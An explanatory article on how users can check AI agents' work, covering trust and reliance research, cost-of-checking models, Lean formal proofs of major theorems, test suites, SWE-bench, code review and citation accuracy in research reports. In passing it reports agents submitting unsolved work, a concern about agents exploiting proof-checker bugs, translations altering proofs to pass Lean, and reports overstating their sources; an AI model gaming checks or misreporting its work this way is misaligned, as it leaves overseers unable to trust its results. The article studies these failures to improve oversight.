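# Making the work of AI agents checkable: reviewable outputs, signals of uncertainty and user oversight

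## Why does trusting an AI agent depend on being able to check its work?

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again, until it stops and reports back. It might run code, search a mailbox, open a web page or send a payment instruction. A person can read a chatbot's whole answer, but an agent may take hundreds of actions, most of them with nobody watching, before it returns a result. Its user then has to decide how far to rely on that result. Research on that decision draws on older work about autopilots and factory controls, experiments with people who receive AI advice, and software engineering, where agents already edit large codebases.

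### Runs and traces

A run (often called a "trajectory" in papers) is the whole sequence of an agent's actions and observations on one task. The trace is the record of the run that the user can see.

In a hypothetical example, a company asks an agent to reconcile the month's supplier invoices with its purchase orders and pay what is due. The agent downloads 60 invoices, reads the supplier and amount from each, looks up the orders, works out what the company owes and sends payments to the bank. It then reports that it reconciled all 60 invoices, paid 57 and held 3 because their delivery records were missing.

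Six of those invoices were corrected copies of bills the company had already paid, but early in the run the agent filed them as new charges. It handled every later step competently. The suppliers work on open orders that have not been used up, so all six copies matched an order and the company paid six bills twice. Every figure in the agent's closing message is accurate, but the user cannot learn of the mistake from it.

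In long runs, an early error often becomes an input to later steps, each of which can be correct given what came before. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of a single planning error that causes four visible defects. A reviewer who fixes only the defects leaves the planning error in place. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. If each of 40 steps has an independent 1% chance of an uncorrected error, only about 67% of runs finish without one. A submission is also weak evidence that the agent solved the task. Jarmak reports a set of 1,750 runs on 50 coding tasks in which one model submitted work every time, but an external check found that it had solved the task in 44% of trials.

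The user of the invoice agent could have caught the duplicates at several points. Before the run, the agent could have written out its plan and assumptions. A plan is one kind of intermediate artefact, which is something reviewable that exists before or alongside the final result. A bookkeeper who knows the suppliers would have questioned a line such as "treat every file in the folder as a separate charge", although reviewing the plan wouldn't catch an amount the agent misreads an hour later. During the run, the user could have followed the trace, or the agent could have paused at an approval prompt, a request to allow one particular action before taking it. After the run, the user has the most to check, including the bank statement, the ledger and all 60 invoices, but the money has already gone and a check can only start the process of recovering it.

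In *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe verification as the user's ability to tell whether an agent's outputs meet the user's stated and unstated requirements. They propose scoring agents on how often a person's verdict agrees with the true one. If agreement means plain accuracy, an agent that is right 95% of the time would score 95% even if users accepted everything without looking.

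### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In ordinary speech, "trust" covers both a feeling about a system and the act of using it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, separates the two. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, or what the person does with the system. Trustworthiness is distinct from both and refers to what the system can actually do.

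Trusting a machine and using it do not always go together. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People also use tools they do not trust. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools and nearly half of those users did not trust the output.

People tend to misuse a system when they trust it more than its abilities justify. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. People who trust a system too little leave it unused even when it would help, as operators did when they rejected automated controllers in paper mills. Trust also has to match what the system can do on each kind of task, so one overall level of trust is not enough. The bookkeeper, for example,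 should trust the invoice agent to read amounts but distrust it on reissued bills.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the common definition of appropriate reliance, which is that people agree with the AI when it is correct and disagree when it is incorrect. Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong. Appropriate reliance is demanding because users have to judge each output individually, and a good general impression of the system isn't enough for that. Fok and Weld argue that someone who cannot verify an answer can only follow the AI blindly or disregard it.

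### When a check pays

Checking takes time, and sometimes it takes more than it is worth. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output contains an error, d the chance that the check finds an error that is there, L the loss that finding it prevents, and c the cost of checking.

Suppose the probability p that the invoice agent makes a wrong payment is 0.1, and fixing one takes 200 minutes of phone calls and ledger corrections. Comparing the invoice with the order takes 15 minutes and finds half of all errors. The expected saving is 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10 minutes, which is less than 15, so the user skips the check. If the software shows the invoice, the order and the delivery record side by side, the comparison takes 5 minutes and is worth making. A 15-minute check is also worth making if adding the supplier's earlier invoices lets it find nine errors in ten, because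 the expected saving is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 200 = 18 minutes.

In the first case, the user did nothing foolish but still accepts every wrong payment, which is one payment in ten. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the accepted answer was right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether accepting it was a sensible policy given what the person could know. Skipping the check fails the first standard but meets the second, so telling this user to be more careful is unlikely to achieve much.

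*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the same trade-off for a worker who can hand a task to an AI and choose how hard to verify the result. The gain from verifying is the AI's failure rate, times the chance of detection, times the value of correcting a failure after subtracting the labour of redoing the work, minus the effort of verifying. In the model, the worker does best by delegating everything or nothing, so a slight difference in the ability to spot errors can move a person from one way of working to another. The size of the loss also depends on who bears it. Suppose a double payment loses the bookkeeper 200 minutes and the company the equivalent of 2,000. A 15-minute check is then not worthwhile for the bookkeeper, whose expected saving is 10 minutes, but it is for the company, whose expected saving is equivalent to 100. This result does not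 depend on assuming that the worker is biased or lazy.

A person can usually choose how long to check a piece of work, whether for two minutes or for twenty. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of having missed an error decays exponentially with time. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. That expected saving is the chance that an error remains, divided by the average number of minutes it takes to find one, times the minutes saved by catching it. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, and loses 600 minutes if it gets out but 10 if the worker repairs it in time. Catching it saves 590 minutes, so the worker should stop when the remaining chance of an error reaches 5/590, about 0.85%.

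As long as the AI errs more often than that threshold, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the worker stops checking sooner, at the same residual risk of error. Making errors easier to find does lower that risk. The exact result depends on the assumed shape of the search, and Lijo finds that the residual risk varies under other shapes.

Misjudging an AI's reliability is harmful, and overestimating it is worse than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per task on the clock but loses 33.5 minutes in total once the extra errors are counted. A worker who makes the opposite mistake loses about 7 minutes. An experiment found a similar effect of overestimating reliability, though its reviewer was an AI model and it tested no people. When told that the drafter's error rate was a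 tenth of its true value, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, against none when it had the true rate.

The user also needs evidence to estimate p. To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate on some kind of task is below 0.85%, someone must check 352 outputs and find no errors. A user who reasonably stops checking is therefore relying on checks that someone made earlier.

### The maze experiments

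In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea that people's willingness to check AI advice depends on how much effort checking takes. Explanations ought to help people notice wrong advice, but repeated experiments had found that they did not. The researchers proposed that reading the explanation in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task, so people reasonably skipped it.

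Five studies with 731 people tested this. Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested which one was right. Its suggestions were correct 80% of the time. The studies measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

In the first study, some participants also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze. The drawn path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. It made no difference in small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, because anyone can solve a small maze unaided. They had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes but did not find one. The second study replaced the drawing with written directions ("left, up, right"), which contain the same information but take far more work to follow. Overreliance was higher with written directions than with the drawn path, and no different from overreliance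 with no explanation.

In a third, exploratory study, the path turned blue wherever it illegally crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. The fourth study raised the reward for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents, and overreliance fell, as expected if people weigh what they could lose by being wrong. In the last study, participants chose between mazes with and without the drawn path at different rates of pay. They gave up more pay for the path when mazes were harder, and more for a drawn path than for a written one.

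These results fit the account well, but they do not separate the effects of c and d, because a drawn path is both quick to follow and nearly certain to expose an error. Every wrong path in the studies ran through a wall, by design, to keep the quality of explanations out of the comparison. As a result, c fell and d rose together.

Few real tasks are as easy to check as the maze. Fok and Weld consider it unusual and compare it to mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to confirm. In five of the 29 experimental comparisons in their table, explanations clearly helped the human and AI together do better than either alone, and in all five the explanation let people verify the answer. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results had been published, so the pattern is only suggestive.

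### Faster checks that catch less

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 70% of the facts were correct. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI-written explanation of the answer.

| Support shown | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements correct |
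|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% |

The explanation was the fastest aid, but the people who used it caught the fewest errors. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, partly because most answers were right, so accepting them was correct. On the wrong answers alone, the explanation group did clearly worse. Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each answer, which is roughly what many products do. Retrieved paragraphs saved less time but let readers judge the answers for themselves.

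Other studies support this. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people were given exam problems too hard for them to solve, with AI answers that were right half the time. The paper's accuracy figures imply that people shown only the answer accepted about 61% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones. Those also shown an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 75% and 58%, and those shown arguments on both sides accepted 68% and 47%. Each condition had 25 people, so the differences for wrong answers could be noise.

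It is less clear whether people make this trade-off outside the laboratory. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a chatbot's output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), Biswas and Lin examined logs of real conversations and found that users visibly checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers they could have questioned. The true rate is uncertain because logs don't include what people look up elsewhere, and survey answers can reflect what people like to believe about themselves.

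Other people's checking habits may matter too. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) found in a computer simulation that making verification easier did not by itself repair collective overreliance, because simulated users kept copying others who did not check, but that making verification visible to others did repair it. No experiment with people supports this result, but it points to a social influence that the inequality leaves out.

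### What a design can change

The tools that designers offer for checking differ in which term of the inequality they change. Some mainly lower c. A link that opens at the supporting passage saves the user from searching for it, and a short list of changes saves them from reading every file. Chatbots could provide links more often. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of chatbot answers invoked research, reports or experts, while 1.33% included a web address. Other tools mainly raise d. A test that compares each new invoice with past payments will catch a duplicate that a tired reader misses, and a formal proof can rule out a whole class of error if it proves the statement the user cares about. Approval prompts affect L because the user checks the work before any money is sent.

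Signals of uncertainty change none of these, but they show the user where p is high. In the earlier payments example, the error rate was 10%, and a 15-minute check that found half the errors was not worth making. Suppose the agent now flags 20 of every 100 payments, and that 40% of the flagged payments are wrong, against 2.5% of the rest. Checking a flagged payment saves 0.4 × 0.5 × 200 = 40 minutes on average, while checking an unflagged one saves 2.5. The user therefore spends 300 minutes checking the 20 flagged payments, saves 800, and leaves the other 80 unchecked. The user saves this much only if the agent flags the right payments and its stated chances of error are close to the real ones, a property called calibration.

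## What do tests, formal proofs and code review establish?

Proof checkers require the least human judgment. Test suites require more, because someone has to decide whether the tests cover what matters. In code review, the reviewer has to judge the whole change.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI models write mathematics as code so that a computer can check every step. Lean is a widely used example. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

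To prove a theorem in Lean, one first states it and then writes the proof. Lean expands the proof into a full derivation, in which every step applies one of a fixed set of logical rules to definitions, earlier theorems or axioms (statements that mathematicians accept without proof). A small program called the kernel checks the derivation and rejects it if any step does not follow. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so a proof that passes is as trustworthy from an unreliable author as from anyone else.

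An author could still assume what they ought to prove. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and anyone can declare a new axiom. To reveal such assumptions, Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs only three standard axioms, including one that lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection. The reader of a checked proof therefore has to examine the theorem's statement, the definitions of its terms and the list of axioms, however long the proof is.

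### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the inputs at which the zeta function equals 0, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof consisted of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 47,000 hours, or more than 20 working years, to read it.

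Lean's users and developers certified the proof the next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on four grounds:

- The statement is right. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file of raw proof.
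- The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- The proof is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted it. They ran on an inert export, where malicious code hidden in the source files could not interfere.

Only the first ground depends on people reading mathematics, and they had little to read. In words, Mathlib's statement is:

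*Let s be a complex number with ζ(s) = 0. If s ≠ 1 and s is not a negative even number (−2, −4 and so on), its real part is 1/2.*

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes each condition in turn to show what it does. Zeta is zero at every negative even number, so if the statement did not exclude them, s = −2 would be a counterexample and the statement would be false. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because zeta has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. The construction in Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) happens to give about −0.977. Loeffler's first version of the statement lacked the condition, and two other mathematicians pointed out the danger. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would have been false whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is true. Because the value is not 0, the condition changes nothing,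 but it took people who knew both the zeta function and Lean to notice the possible problem.

Alpöge's code also proves a more general hypothesis about related functions. All its statements and the list of axioms come to about 24 lines.

The machine checks took much less time than a human reading would have. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded that nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepted the full exported proof in under 28 minutes. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the checks on servers at the University of Waterloo. Every file compiled, Lean's own kernel accepted them all, and the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms.

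On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Six kernels accepted it in Rubinstein's test, which took five hours. This shorter proof is no more certain than the longer one, but people have a better chance of studying it. The text of the statements is the same in both, but the proofs use different versions of Mathlib, in which some lower-level definitions differ. Artificial Wasteland notes that Sutherland has not formally checked that the versions are equivalent.

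Checking a very large formal proof requires a powerful computer. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes how a computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile 13 million lines of Lean that Anthropic had generated to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

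A pass also does not show why the theorem is true. Rubinstein has used AI models to help write a 265-page working guide to the Riemann proof. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in classical terms but does not prove any of them outright. The Lean code does prove the theorem, but mathematicians do not yet have a complete account they can read.

A pass also doesn't establish that a written paper accompanying the code is correct. An AI model translating a written proof into Lean can get Lean to accept the result by changing the argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up, and finds that the two do not correspond. The theorem still holds, because Lean checked a proof of it, but anyone who wants to build on the method in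 the written proof has to check that method separately.

### Errors in the checker

The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the file exploited a missing check in the kernel. Another researcher reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the file, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed.

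A second checker therefore helps only if its bugs differ from the first one's and the user keeps both up to date. Some people worried that an AI agent asked for a hard proof might look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an agent try this unless asked to. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, still puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones and recommends the strictest level of checking for them.

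### Verified software

Developers can also write a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program must do, and prove that the program satisfies it for every possible input.

Lean's developers used this method to protect Lean itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. This rules out programming mistakes in the checking code, and con-leche is still fast enough to check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

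Users still have to trust the official kernel, which checked the consistency proof, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now go unnoticed only if it occurred in two unrelated compilers.

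Few companies can prove properties of all the code they run. For Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, Amazon's cloud division uses a method that takes less work. According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved security properties of the model. They then ran the model and the production code on the same inputs and compared the results. The proof covers only the model, and these tests are the evidence that the production code matches it.

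### A valid proof of the wrong thing

Someone could prove that the invoice agent's payment program never pays the same invoice number from one supplier twice. But if each of the six corrected copies has a new number, the program satisfies its specification and the company still pays six bills twice. The company needed a guarantee that it never pays twice for one delivery. Lean cannot detect the difference between the two guarantees, because nothing in the code describes how suppliers reissue their bills.

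Authors tend to quickly discover mistakes that make a specification false, because no proof of it will pass. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard gives a plausible Lean version that also allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous because its proof can pass, so the mistake may go unnoticed.

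In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with code and found that for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that this code proved the main result, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

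Definitions can also be too long for anyone to check casually. The company Axiom Math produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the list's exceptional cases. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for errors such as leaving out a group, which would make the theorem false, so no proof would pass. But if the definitions added a spurious entry, the theorem could still be true and provable while being weaker than the real one.

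### What passing tests show

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The function below is meant to check whether the company has already paid an invoice, and two tests follow it.

```python
def already_paid(invoice, paid):
    return invoice["number"] in [p["number"] for p in paid]

paid = [{"supplier": "Acme", "number": "1042"}]

assert already_paid({"supplier": "Acme", "number": "1042"}, paid)
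assert not already_paid({"supplier": "Acme", "number": "1043"}, paid)
```

Both tests pass, but the function ignores the supplier's name. If another supplier also sends a bill numbered 1042, the program treats it as paid and never pays it. An attempt to prove that the function flags a bill as a repeat only when it comes from the same supplier would have failed and exposed the bug. A third test would have exposed it too, if someone had thought to write it. Neither would reveal that the function treats a corrected copy numbered 1042-R as a new bill, unless its author already knew that suppliers reissue bills this way.

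Tests are weaker evidence when the agent writes them along with the code. An agent that mistakes corrected copies of bills for new charges may well write a test that expects the program to pay them. Wang and colleagues point out that developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, so the tests are usually written with the code and are not independent of it. The user then has to check whether the tests express what they wanted, as well as checking the code. Wang and colleagues still see value in a test that records a requirement once and saves people from rechecking it after every change.

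A record that work passed a check can also mislead. Jarmak separates whether a verifier ran properly on the intended version of the work from whether its verdict can distinguish good work from bad. If an agent edits the code after the last test run, a pass from even a good set of tests applies to the earlier version, not the code the user is looking at.

### SWE-bench Verified

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified offers a large body of evidence about tests. Epoch AI describes it as 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. An agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a change. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and tests of unrelated features that passed before must still pass.

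OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified but stopped using it in February 2026. One reason was that models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise their scores without making them better programmers. The other was that many of the tests were poor. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. The audit selected problems on which a model had struggled, so this share does not apply to all 500 problems in the benchmark, but 82 flawed problems would already be 16% of the total.

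In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. OpenAI gives the example of a test that fails unless the solution contains a function named "get_annotation". In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. One task came from a change that had fixed three bugs, but its description covered only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* attributes such problems to the tests' origin, because programmers in open-source projects write them to confirm one particular change rather than to define a standard that any good solution could meet.

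These flaws make tests reject good work, but tests also accept bad work. The research organisation METR had four maintainers of three software projects in the benchmark review 296 AI-generated changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, after allowing for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging adds it to the project.)

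Maintainers rejected some changes that would have worked, because they also care about style and how easy the code is to maintain. But The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors, where the agent had not fixed the underlying problem even though the tests passed. METR warns against reading the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback. They also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share may be different for current models. The coding company Cognition has since made a benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, that measures whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change.

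### Reading the code change

In code review, a person reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the project. A reviewer can notice a missing requirement or a poor design choice that no test covers. An approval is more reliable when the reviewer has read the change carefully, but it does not show whether they did.

In *Reading Between the Lines* (2024), Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers using a code-completion assistant spent 22.4% of their session verifying its suggestions, which were usually short. An agent can change many files at once. In *WAYPOINT* (2026), a study of how developers review agents' plans, Felder, Cena and Chen interviewed a developer who recalled getting "a huge changeset that I cannot review" after letting an agent work without a plan.

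Agents also tend to write more code than the task needs. Wang and colleagues found that agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems were consistently longer than the original human fixes, even for models with high success rates. All of this makes checking more work. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), Zhong and colleagues found that reviews of agent-written code can take more interaction than reviews of code written by people.

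Reviewers may respond by looking less closely. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu et al., 2026) found that as reviewers saw more changes from agents, they approved more of them and wrote fewer comments on individual lines. The title suggests habituation, but reviewers may instead have learned that an agent's changes are usually sound, in which case it is reasonable to check each one less closely. Telling the two explanations apart would require a count of the defects that reviewers missed, because counts of approvals and comments fit both.

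Developers' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. Felder and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced open-source developers took longer on their tasks with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. In another, people who wrote code with an AI assistant introduced more security vulnerabilities but rated their code as more secure.

### Do AI reviewers relieve the person?

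AI models can find defects that people have missed. Breitner writes that the community had found very few serious bugs in Lean's checkers over many years, until capable models led to a burst of discoveries in 2026. A false proof that the kernel accepts is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the file, so nobody has to trust the model that found it. The checks of the Riemann proof did not depend on trusting AI either. Sutherland and Rubinstein each had an AI coding agent run them, but compilers and kernels produced the results, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that others could repeat the work.

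An AI reviewer that only approves or rejects a change gives the user much less evidence. It may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code, particularly if both run on the same model. It can also be careless for reasons unrelated to the work. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer let wrong figures through when it had been told that the drafter rarely made mistakes.

In Tau Ceti, the library behind Axiom's classification proof, people set the direction, AI contributors write and review the code, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs, according to Lean's website. The kernel rejects an invalid proof even if a careless AI reviewer approves it. But it doesn't check whether the definitions match the intended concepts, so a mistake in a definition can leave a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

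Judging an AI reviewer by how often it agrees with a person can make it seem better than it is. Jarmak gives an example that fits code review. Suppose a person and an AI model each judge 100 changes. Both approve 85, both reject 5, and they disagree on the other 10, with each approving 5 that the other rejects. They agree 90% of the time, but two reviewers who each approved 90 changes at random would agree 82% of the time. The agreement rate also doesn't show the most important errors, which are the 5 changes the AI approved out of the 10 that the person rejected.

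A team that wants to know whether it can rely on an AI reviewer should therefore test it on changes with known defects, because random samples contain too few of them. In another of Jarmak's examples, 20 of 1,000 items have defects, so a representative sample of 100 contains only 2, and missing one of those lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak proposes instead taking 40 items each from the routine, borderline and defective groups, then weighting the results by how common each group is in practice.

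## Do citations make an agent's report checkable?

A research agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with links to its sources. A proof kernel or test suite can't check such a report, because its claims are about the world and are written in ordinary prose. The reader can use the links to check it, but a link helps only if the page supports the claim and the reader can find the supporting passage quickly.

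Some agents write each citation together with its sentence, while the source text is still in the model's input. Others write the text first and then look for pages that match it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier comparison that found a trade-off between the number of claims that get a citation and the number of citations that are correct. A link added afterwards shows only that some page seems to agree with the claim, not where the claim came from.

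### Three tests for a link

Suppose the company with the invoice agent asks a research agent how serious double payments are. The report includes this sentence, with a link to a survey by an accountants' association:

*Duplicate payments cost mid-sized companies 2% of their annual spending.*

The link works and leads to a survey about duplicate payments that contains the figure 2%. But the survey found that companies paid 2% of their invoices twice and got most of the money back. It therefore does not support the claim, which is the most important thing to check about a citation. A reader who opens the survey and only looks for "2%" will not notice the problem.

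A program can test whether a link works. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) checks dead links against the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. It classifies a dead link as invented if the archive has no copy of the page, since a copy would show that the page once existed. This method mislabels real pages that the archive never saved.

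Invented links now seem to be rare. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that 1–2% of the cited links were invented. Nearly all citations pointed to pages the search tool had just returned, so the models seldom had to produce an address from memory.

Support is harder to judge, partly because it comes in degrees. The grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, count a source that backs only part of a claim as partial support. They also distinguish support from truth, since a cited page can back a false claim or fail to back a true one. Graders may not excuse a bad citation just because another source confirms the claim, which is sensible because the reader has only the cited link to check.

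### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model, working as an agent with web search, wrote a report in Markdown, a text format that marks links and headings with simple symbols. A program with no AI model in it then split the report into sentences and paired each citation with the sentence it followed. The program also paired the citation with any preceding sentences that had none, because writers often put one citation at the end of a passage.

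The software then fetched every cited page and gave each pair three pass-or-fail scores. A link failed if the page was missing, blocked or too slow to load. An AI model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim. It also judged whether the page supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates, and failed the pair if the page contradicted them, left them out or was unclear. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

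| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

All eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored above 94% for working links and above 80% for relevance, but between 39% and 77% for whether the cited pages supported their claims. GPT-5.4 had one dead link in 2,159 checks, yet its cited pages supported fewer than half of its claims. The three open models often produced no usable report and succeeded on 17–40% of the questions.

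A claim could fail because the cited page left it out, so these figures do not mean that half the claims were false. Some failures may also come from the method. The program could pair a citation with an earlier sentence that the agent never meant it to cover, and a sentence that combines facts from two pages could fail against each page separately. The relevance judge was given only 5,000 characters of each page, so it could miss a relevant passage further down. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the support judgements, to calibrate the AI judge. The models are now several releases old.

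Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that an agent could make. Support for GPT-5.4's claims fell from 79% with 2 calls to 46% with 10 and 17% with 150. Support for Claude Opus 4.6's claims fell less, from 80% to 74% and then 58%. Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout, so a reader would have seen no obvious sign of the drop in support.

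The researchers attribute the fall to information overload. Another possible explanation is that an agent makes more specific claims after a longer search, which a page is less likely to support in every detail. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a user would be wrong to take a long search by these two models as a sign of careful work.

Reading more of each source seems to improve support for an agent's claims, which is the opposite of the effect of collecting more sources. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) gave a small model that runs on a laptop between 400 and 1,500 characters of each source. Support for its claims rose from 45% to 58% with the longer extracts. But the model still cited only about 40% of the papers that human experts had cited on the same questions, because its search tool had not found the rest. A report can therefore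 represent its sources fairly even when the search has returned the wrong ones.

### Claims stronger than their sources

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) measured a subtler fault in research reports by models of late 2026. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, they checked whether each main conclusion was stronger or broader than the evidence in the cited documents. They call this fault smoothing, because the agent turns mixed evidence into one confident statement.

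A hypothetical report concludes that automatic matching prevents double payments, and cites three studies. Two found fewer double payments, but the third found no effect on reissued bills, which the invoice agent had trouble with. A reader who opens only the first two studies will find support for the conclusion and won't learn that it fails for reissued bills.

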